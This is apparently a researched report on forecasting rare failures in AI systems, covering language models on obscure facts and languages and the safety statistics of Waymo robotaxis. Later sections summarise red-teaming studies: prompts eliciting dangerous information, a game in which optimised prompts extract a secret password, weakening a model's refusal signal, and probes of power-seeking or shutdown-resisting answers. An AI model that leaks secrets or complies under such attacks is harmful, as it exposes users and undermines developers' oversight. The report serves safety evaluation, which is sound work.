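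These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later models work through problems step by step. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it returned when the tasks were harder. For example, when sorting words that all began with the letter i, o1 did worse in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order. Even where accuracy was nearly equal, o1 sometimes needed far more steps for the rare task.

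### Rare facts and unfamiliar languages in 2026

Newer tests use unusual programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) tested five leading models on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in five obscure languages, even with documentation and several attempts. The code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects labelled as Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays.

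Three months later, most of that gap had closed for the best systems. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models run code, see the results and try again. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems on average across four of the languages. On Brainfuck, it often wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code. When the researchers banned this method, it solved 29 Brainfuck problems, down from 79. The point at which a system starts to fail therefore depends on its tools as well as its training data.

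Weaker systems benefited much less. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 averaged 25% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 averaged 11%. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test that uses popular Python projects, all six systems scored within seven percentage points of one another. An insurer with records only of ordinary Python work would have little idea how differently the systems perform on unfamiliar work.

Rarity also doesn't explain which languages were hardest. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 solved every problem in Whitespace, which has 125 labelled projects, but only 15% in Brainfuck, which has 16 times as many. The languages are awkward by design, so these tests don't separate the effect of scarce data from the difficulty of the languages themselves.

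Factual questions isolate the effect of rarity better. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity. The best models answered nearly all of the easiest questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 67% right in the sixth tier, and the best models got 22–28% in the seventh, partly by lucky guessing. Some of the decline from tier to tier is built in, because Li sorted the questions partly by which of six reference models could answer them. The effect of model size is more informative. Among 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) added about 16 percentage points to overall accuracy. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size.

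Language models sometimes give wrong answers about facts they appear to have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Leading models could complete 95–98% of the facts when given the preceding passage, which suggests that they had stored them. But without step-by-step reasoning, the same models could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of the facts. Rare facts were only slightly less likely to be stored than popular ones, but often more than 25 percentage points less likely to be recalled. With reasoning, the models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

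These findings are compatible with Li's. Wikipedia is a standard part of training data, while Li's hardest questions include ones about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, who may barely appear in that data. The Kalai–Vempala bound applies only to facts absent from a model's training data. Failures to recall facts that were in the data add to the errors on rare subjects, and developers can reduce these failures without collecting more data.

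Rarity can also make answers less complete without making them much less accurate. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the reference facts about the least popular subjects and 39% about the most popular. The share of its statements that were correct stayed between 75% and 79%. For DeepSeek V3.2, that share was lower for unpopular subjects (51%) than for popular ones (63%).

### Failures on ordinary inputs

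Some failures have little to do with rare data. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". Over ten trials, it answered "two" or "three", but the correct answer is one. Language models process text in chunks, here D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues think the main cause was a poor model for the task rather than an unusual question.

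Models also copy popular misconceptions from their training data. The more often people repeat a falsehood, the more likely a model is to learn it, even though more text about a subject usually reduces errors. Scoring that rewards guessing is a flaw in the training goal rather than in the data, and more text about a subject does not correct it.

Adversarial prompts are an even clearer exception. An attacker who wants a chatbot to give dangerous instructions searches for a prompt that works, rather than waiting for one to come up by chance, and can then use it thousands of times. The Good-Turing estimate is of little use here because it assumes that future prompts come from the same source as past ones.

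A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an ordinary prompt can occasionally produce a very unusual response. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, note that post-training makes unwanted responses improbable but does not necessarily remove them. If a response occurs once in ten million answers, a test of 100,000 answers has a 1% chance of finding it, but a service that gives a billion answers a day would produce it about 100 times daily.

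### Where the training data end

The common claim that AI fails at the edge of its training distribution explains very little if being outside the distribution covers typos, attacks and obscure facts alike. The claim made sense for older systems that sorted pictures into a fixed list of categories, because a picture from any other category was clearly outside. *OODBench* (2026) argues that the boundary is ill-defined for models that combine images with open-ended language. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids a similar difficulty by training a small model on children's stories without typos, so that any typo is certain to be new to it. The paper also treats prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards as outside the distribution.

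A request can also be at the edge of a model's training distribution because of what the model has to do, rather than the words it receives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the training distribution as a weighted mixture of many sources. A broad mixture makes most subjects less unusual to the model, but users' goals and ways of working with it can still be new. For example, a request to book a flight may use entirely familiar words, but the situation is unfamiliar if the model can now spend the customer's money.

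The claim that failures occur in rare situations is circular if researchers call a situation rare whenever a model fails in it. Testing the claim requires a separate measure of rarity, such as the number of GitHub projects in a programming language. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that simple counts from the training data can be used to estimate hallucination rates if the model is well calibrated. But the developers of leading closed models do not publish their training data, and post-training can worsen calibration.

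The Good-Turing estimate has a related difficulty, because someone must decide which observations count as the same kind. Almost every long prompt is unique word for word, so treating each distinct prompt as its own kind would put the chance that the next one is new close to 100%. Models do not fail that often. Grouping prompts by subject gives a lower figure, but no grouping is obviously correct.

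Error rates on rare facts may be fairly predictable. In Li's data, model size alone accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among the 93 models. The particular errors are much less stable. Successive versions of GPT-5 gave the same wrong answer on rare facts less than 10% of the time. An insurer might therefore forecast how many obscure questions the next version will get wrong, but last year's wrong answers would be a poor guide to which questions those will be or how much harm those errors could do.

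## Robotaxis: rare situations and the miles needed to count them

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Its risks are the closest of any AI system's to those covered by ordinary motor insurance, because its failures cause the same kinds of loss as a human driver's and its exposure is easy to measure in miles. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is enough to show that they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not enough to show that they cause fewer deaths.

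### How many miles without a death

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The calculation takes three steps:

1. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, and miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n.
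2. For 95% confidence, a clean record must be so long that cars as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of achieving it. So (1 − F)^n = 0.05.
3. Solving for n gives ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F), which is almost exactly 3/F when F is small. With F at 1.09 per 100 million, n is about 275 million miles.

The same algebra gives a shortcut called the rule of three. If something has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. If a lift has made 30,000 trips without jamming, we can be 95% confident that it jams on fewer than one trip in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

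Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would fail this test 95% of the time, cars with half the human death rate 78% of the time, and cars with a tenth of it 26% of the time. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to estimate a rate to within 20% and to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement on human drivers.

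| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Meeting the actuaries' full credibility standard of 1,082 events would take about 99 billion miles for deaths.

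A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has instead driven most of its miles while carrying passengers. According to Waymo (2026), its total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet added about 50 million in the following three months.

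### A heavy tail of surprises

Developers also use test miles to find and fix dangerous situations. How well this works depends on how many kinds of dangerous situation exist. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this in the 2018 talk *Software Risk and Autonomy* with a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the developers see about 1,000 surprises, roughly ten of each kind, so with luck they can fix every kind and remove the danger. Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each turning up once every 100 billion miles. A billion miles still produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are different, and the developers see only 1% of the kinds. Fixing all of those lengthens the average gap between surprises only from 1 million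 miles to 1.01 million.

A developer could use the Good-Turing estimate to tell which situation it faces. With 100,000 kinds, about 99% of the surprises in the test would be of a kind that appeared only once, which implies that about 99% of future surprises would be of a new kind. With 100 kinds, almost no surprise would be the only one of its kind. However, the estimate requires a log of all surprises, and public crash reports mainly cover those that ended in a collision.

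Koopman offered the heavy tail as a hypothesis, and the title of the slide that introduces it has a question mark. The hypothesis is about the distribution of inputs, not of losses.

The argument that there are very many kinds of rare situation rests partly on the number of ways common things can combine. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop and then continue for the pedestrian's sign, but stay stopped for the worker's until the worker turns it. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs are all common in training data, and the difficulty is in how they are combined. However, the essay also counts any mistake not caused by faulty equipment as an edge case "by definition", which makes the link between rarity and failure circular.

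Rare dangers are hard to learn from even when there is only one kind. Liu and Feng point out in their paper on the "curse of rarity" that almost all driving data show nothing dangerous, so a system can learn very little from them about avoiding danger. At the death rate for human drivers, a million miles of driving has a 99% chance of involving no deaths. Safer cars make the problem worse because they produce fewer of the events that their developers need to study.

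### Injuries and insurance claims

Waymo compares its crash count with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The ranges in the table include chance variation in Waymo's count but not uncertainty in the human rate.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
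| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The comparison includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault. The human figures come from police records in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. It does not adjust for time of day, and its benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars. Waymo's count of serious crashes may be slightly low, because it leaves a crash out of that category until it obtains the police report.

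These flaws are too small to explain an 82% reduction, and an outside study also found a reduction. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had.

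The results for individual cities are less consistent. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of the same study, gives a reduction of 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix. Waymo's own injury figures show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The studies count different crashes, but the choice of benchmark probably matters too. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusted for its cars' heavy use of dense city streets, where human drivers crash more often.

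The rate could be calculated only for Waymo, because neither Cruise nor Zoox published its driverless mileage. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had 50 crashes that someone would probably have reported to the police, and Amazon's Zoox had 10.

Insurance claims provide a third comparison. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, uses data from the reinsurer Swiss Re to study liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. CleanTechnica (2025) reports nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers would have had. Waymo (2024) reports that the reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, compared with drivers of only the newest cars, so modern safety equipment is unlikely to explain the difference.

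The human baseline draws on 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, so the uncertainty in the comparison comes almost entirely from Waymo's 11 claims. Human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo had two, which is clearly lower but compatible with a true reduction anywhere from about 71% to 99%. An insurer using the standard credibility rule would give Waymo's 11 claims a weight of only about 10% when setting a price. The evidence that robotaxis cause fewer claims is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular premium.

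### Deaths and very large claims

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. According to the Denver newspaper Westword, its cars had been in three fatal collisions by August 2026 and were not considered at fault in any of them. Shaban reported on one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. In another, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind as it slowed to turn. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* describes the third, in Dallas, where a vehicle struck a pedestrian and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo.

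The Dallas collision happened after the June cut-off for mileage, so the count is two fatal collisions in 271.3 million miles. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. A count of two is compatible with a true rate between one-twelfth and nearly two and a half times the national rate. The comparison is also rough because the national figure includes motorways and country roads.

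Waymo was to blame for no deaths, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of at-fault deaths at about 1.1 per 100 million miles. That is almost exactly the human rate, but the human rate includes deaths that were not the driver's fault, so the comparison favours the robotaxis. With so few events, one more crash can change the estimate considerably. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported a collision that November involving two Waymos, which left one person with life-threatening injuries.

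RAND's figure of 11 billion miles is for detecting a 20% improvement, and a larger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect. If robotaxis reduced deaths by 80%, about as much as they reduce injury crashes, 578 million new miles would have an 87% chance of showing that they were safer than human drivers. Waymo would drive that far in about three years at its mid-2026 pace.

Much less is known about the size of the largest claims. Much of Waymo's record consists of minor collisions. In 41% of its collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Only about 2% of its injury crashes were serious, compared with about 6% for human drivers. This suggests that typical severity has fallen along with frequency, perhaps because the cars keep to speed limits. But these figures are little guide to extreme cases. A robotaxi that stopped on a railway line could cause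 a loss as large as the Great Heck crash.

A crash can also cost the operator far more than the liability claim. Teoh and colleagues note that one crash each was enough to shut down self-driving programmes at Uber and Cruise. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A liability record would include the Cruise victim's injuries as one entry, but not the value of the abandoned business.

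### Failures across a whole fleet

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for an answer blocked the road.

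City officials counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area, which means many must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and getting in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

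A single dark traffic light is a routine problem, and the cars mostly handled it, but this time hundreds of cars had the same problem at once. If 800 cars each request help once an hour and each request takes a minute to answer, about 13 remote workers are busy on average. If each car requests help every five minutes instead, that number rises to 160. Records of individual cars on ordinary days would not reveal this weakness, however many miles they covered. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

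Waymo's cars also shared a different kind of fault, which led them to pass stopped school buses illegally. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. The Robot Report describes a video of a Waymo failing to do so in Atlanta in September 2025 and a federal investigation the following month. It also describes 19 similar cases that the Austin school district had listed since the start of the school year. Waymo issued a recall and updated its software, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026).

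School buses are common, so this failure was not one of Koopman's 100,000 rare surprises, but it does cast doubt on the assumption that developers can fix any problem they have seen. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymos to stop for its buses. He suspects the fault lies in systems that learn the whole task of driving at once, because it can be hard to work out which training examples will correct a recurring error.

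Waymo's crash comparison counts only collisions, so it leaves out blocked ambulances and illegally passed school buses unless a collision results. The losses were also small for a common shock, and an insurer can more easily absorb a fault that causes 19 incidents over several months than one that causes 19 in an afternoon. But every car running the same software has the same faults, so claims from one fleet are less independent than claims from the same number of human drivers.

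### Software updates and new roads

A software update can change how every car in a fleet drives within days, whereas a human driver's habits change slowly. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that each update, equipment change or expansion into a new area can make past data a worse guide to the future. A new version might be safer on average and still have a serious new fault.

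Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total, that splitting the data would leave too little in each part, and that researchers studying automatic braking routinely combine different manufacturers' systems. This is reasonable for judging what the service has done so far, but it works less well for predicting the performance of the next version, which Waymo assesses separately before release.

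How much an update weakens the evidence depends on how rare the outcome is. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars have two or three injury crashes a week, while human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the increase would be obvious within a couple of weeks. Deaths are too rare to reveal a change that quickly. If only the latest 50 million miles were relevant, even a record with no deaths could rule out only death rates above about 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Discarding all earlier miles after each update would be too strict, because most updates leave much of the driving behaviour unchanged. But there is no agreed way to decide how much of the old record to keep.

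Expanding to new roads creates the same problem. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, where it has driven relatively little, and covers cities with hardly any snow. Motorways are especially concerning because a crash at 70 mph can do far more harm than one at 25 mph. An update that fixes the school-bus fault, or an expansion that adds millions of miles, can therefore improve the service while weakening the evidence about its worst outcomes.

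### Simulation, remote help and stopping

Developers reasonably reply to the argument from endless surprises that a car does not need a separate solution for each one. If it can recognise that a situation is unfamiliar, it can slow down, stop or ask a person for help, and the same response will work in thousands of different situations. Koopman's own *Software Risk and Autonomy* describes a version of this in which a simple program, easier to verify than the learned driving system, watches for unsafe behaviour and triggers a safe response. The abstract of his 2018 position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, likewise calls for cars that can detect when they encounter a surprise.

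Simulation also lets developers rerun dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react. These results are encouraging for the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers already have, but they cannot cover crashes that only a robotaxi would cause. Koopman points out that simulation tests only what the developers have thought of.

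Remote assistance can deal with situations that nobody anticipated, and Koopman considers it essential for most robotaxi services today. But the car must detect when it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant must then understand the scene, have the time and controls to resolve it, and avoid mistakes that the car cannot detect. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB, the federal agency investigating the crash, reports that an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Remote assistants can help after a collision, but they usually cannot prevent one that develops in a second or two.

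Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that these safeguards work well in unexpected situations that affect one car at a time. They are less dependable when a single event affects the whole fleet. One car stopping on a quiet street is usually safe, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a city's emergency services. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the event that caused the cars to need help also threatened their ability to request it.

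Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts and revising its emergency plans. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. A major earthquake could cut power, damage roads and overload phone networks across a city at once, and 271.3 million miles of mostly ordinary driving provide almost no evidence about how the fleet would respond.

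## Forecasting a chatbot's worst response from a small test

A developer might test a chatbot on a thousand prompts and then release it to people who send billions. If none of the thousand draws a harmful reply, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.3%, which still allows three million failures per billion prompts. But a language model assigns a probability to every reply it could give, so a tester can measure how likely a harmful reply was even when the model gave a harmless one. An engineer testing a car, by contrast, learns little from a crash-free mile about how close the car came to crashing.

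In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict failures that had not yet happened. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

### A line through the ten worst prompts

The method starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt draws a given unwanted behaviour from a model. Even a prompt that a model nearly always refuses may have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The forecast takes five steps:

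1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each one into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher score means a more dangerous prompt.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The i-th highest of m scores gets a rarity of i/(m + 1), so the top prompt in a test of 999 counts as a one-in-1,000 prompt.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the rarity and the slope a is negative.
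5. Extend the line to a rarity of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts after release. This gives a score of −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

The double logarithm keeps the forecast between 0 and 1 however far the line extends. Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the worst elicitation probability by the same fraction.

Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has a probability of 10^(−8) and the worst in a thousand has 10^(−6). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the line predicts that it will shrink by another quarter, to 4.5, for the worst prompt in ten thousand, and by a quarter again for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

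| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 12 |

Small differences in the test can change the forecast a lot. If the worst prompt in the thousand had a probability of 1 in 320,000, about three times higher, the forecast for a million prompts would rise from 1 in 340 to 1 in 61. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the line less sensitive to any single point, but in a test of a thousand prompts all ten come from the top 1%.

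The straight line is an assumption. In extreme value theory, it holds if the scores have a tail index of 0. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with the scaling laws of AI training, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. The main evidence for it is how well the forecasts performed.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 19 kinds of dangerous information and had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, not of harmful replies in general. They then used small samples of prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt would be in much larger samples.

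When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the combinations they tried, with tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have missed by more than a factor of 1,000. However, most of the probabilities being forecast were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

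Underestimates are the dangerous errors, because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. The simpler method relies mostly on typical prompts, which are a poor guide to the worst ones. The gap was much wider when Jones and colleagues forecast what share of prompts would exceed a set danger level that no prompt in the test had reached. The first method was off by a factor of about 6 on average, and the simpler one by about 4,500.

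A more realistic experiment counted any reply that contained the key information. It sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that no prompt would be worse than the worst one in the test, which is Taleb's Lucretius fallacy, gave forecasts that were off by a factor of about 3 on average. In some cases the worst elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger sample. The method predicted this in 75% of those cases.

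The method also worked on prompts that were not attacks. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 sets of developer instructions, like those used to turn a model into a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown. When no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, forecasts of the bad answer's highest probability were again off by a factor of about 1.5. A model's answers to these questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

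These deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would mean running a billion prompts. The test prompts also came from the same source as the later ones. In real use, attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. A developer could update the forecast with real prompts after release, but for the first forecast has to assume that the test prompts resemble later ones.

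### Three ways the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. Apart from a remainder that is small for some kinds of tail but not for others, they show that

forecast score − actual worst score = T + C − G

where T is sampling noise, C comes from curvature in the tail, and G comes from a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks.

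Sampling noise comes from chance differences in which prompts end up in the test and the deployment. The method treats the top prompt of 999 as a one-in-1,000 prompt, but half the time it is rarer than one in 1,440. This makes scores seem to climb faster than they do as prompts get rarer, so the forecast tends to be too high. In the example above, the bias would typically turn a true worst case of 1 in 32,000 into a forecast of about 1 in 12,000. It may also be why Jones and colleagues underestimated the worst prompt only 34% of the time instead of half. A different rule for assigning rarities removes the bias, but the forecasts still vary by chance.

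Because the forecast extends a straight line, it will be too low if each tenfold increase in prompts raises the worst score by more than the previous one did, and too high if each increase raises it by less.

If the test misses a rare kind of prompt, the forecast will be too low, sometimes by a lot. The line fitted to the test scores then describes only the common kinds, whose scores may contain no information about the rare one. A better method of fitting the line can't fix this.

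Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For eleven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, they measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Each forecast used only 44 prompts. For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This factor did not consistently rise or fall with model size. It was 55 for the smallest Gemma model, 5 for the next smallest and 246 for the largest.

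There are at least two possible reasons why this result is much worse than that of Jones and colleagues. The test used 44 prompts, less than half as many as their smallest test. Their prompts on each subject also came from one model following one instruction, while real users are far more varied. The result does not show whether curvature or a missing kind of prompt caused the difference, since a few unusual prompts at the top of a sample can look much like a curve. Schwarzer and Niekum also found that the method's forecasts for real conversations were too high on average for some other measures, including the length of the reply, probably because those measures have a ceiling.

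### The password game

Schwarzer and Niekum studied the missing kind of prompt on its own by building a game in which they knew exactly what was missing. They gave a small Qwen3 model a password and told the model never to reveal it. Each prompt was an attempt to extract the password, and the prompt's elicitation probability was the chance that the model's reply would begin with the password.

Nearly all the prompts came from four families of moderately effective tricks. The other 0.32% ended in strings of characters that an algorithm had optimised against this model. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these ((1 − 0.0032)^44), whereas a deployment of 891 prompts contains about three on average.

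The tester cannot tell from the test that the optimised prompts are missing. The test has about 11 prompts from each of the four families, so no family appears only once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of meeting a new kind is therefore zero. A test would need about 940 prompts, more than the whole deployment, to have a 95% chance of including at least one optimised prompt. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 57.

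### Retraining the model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution, forecastability training, changes the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test and a large mock deployment, fitted the line to the test, and measured how far the highest deployment scores were from the line. They then adjusted the model to reduce that distance.

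Training a model to be more predictable can also make it more dangerous. An early version of the training reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any adjustment that reduced the error by making a prompt riskier.

With this safeguard, the squared error fell about 60-fold on passwords that the researchers had kept out of training. The typical error fell from a factor of 57 to less than 2. Two simpler remedies, correcting the forecast statistically and training the model directly not to leak, each reduced the squared error less than 6-fold. Direct training made leaks about as unlikely as forecastability training did, so making a model safer does not automatically make its remaining failures easier to forecast.

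The 60-fold figure overstates the practical benefit. After training, the worst prompt had a leak probability of roughly 10^(−41), which is too small for an accurate forecast to matter. Part of the improvement also came from the high scores moving closer together, which reduces every kind of error. When Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for this effect in a harder version of the game, they found that the squared error had become about five times larger.

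They also tried a gentler method that keeps the model close to its original state. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in the harder game and 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts, where it helped in 33 of 40 held-out sets. Most of the improvement remained after the same adjustment. These gains are modest, but they are better evidence for the idea because the models still answered ordinary questions normally and their failures were still likely enough to matter.

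When Schwarzer and Niekum first tried the method on toxic prompts, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models had stopped working and answered most ordinary questions with rows of asterisks. The researchers do not count those runs as evidence for the method.

The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Training could reduce the danger from the optimised prompts because the mock deployments included them. A more basic limit is that a developer cannot include a kind of attack they have never seen, and would again have only a test of 44 prompts and no warning of the attack.

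### Making failures common enough to count

Extrapolation is necessary only if failures are too rare to observe. Several groups have found ways to make failures common enough to count, and then correct the estimate for the artificial increase. Most of this work holds the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's random choice of words leads to a bad reply.

A quick test can give a good estimate of a chatbot's overall failure rate and still miss half the prompts that can cause a failure. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave a Qwen model 5,694 prompts. When the model answered each prompt five times, 7.50% of replies were unsafe, and 771 prompts drew at least one unsafe reply. When it answered each prompt 150 times, the share of unsafe replies was almost the same, at 7.54%, but 1,554 prompts drew at least one.

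In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect with 313 plainly harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely reply to each. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

Ten thousand replies per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made a deliberately unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal signal that leads it to refuse. They collected replies from the unsafe version and gave each harmful one a weight to reflect how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

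estimated rate = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

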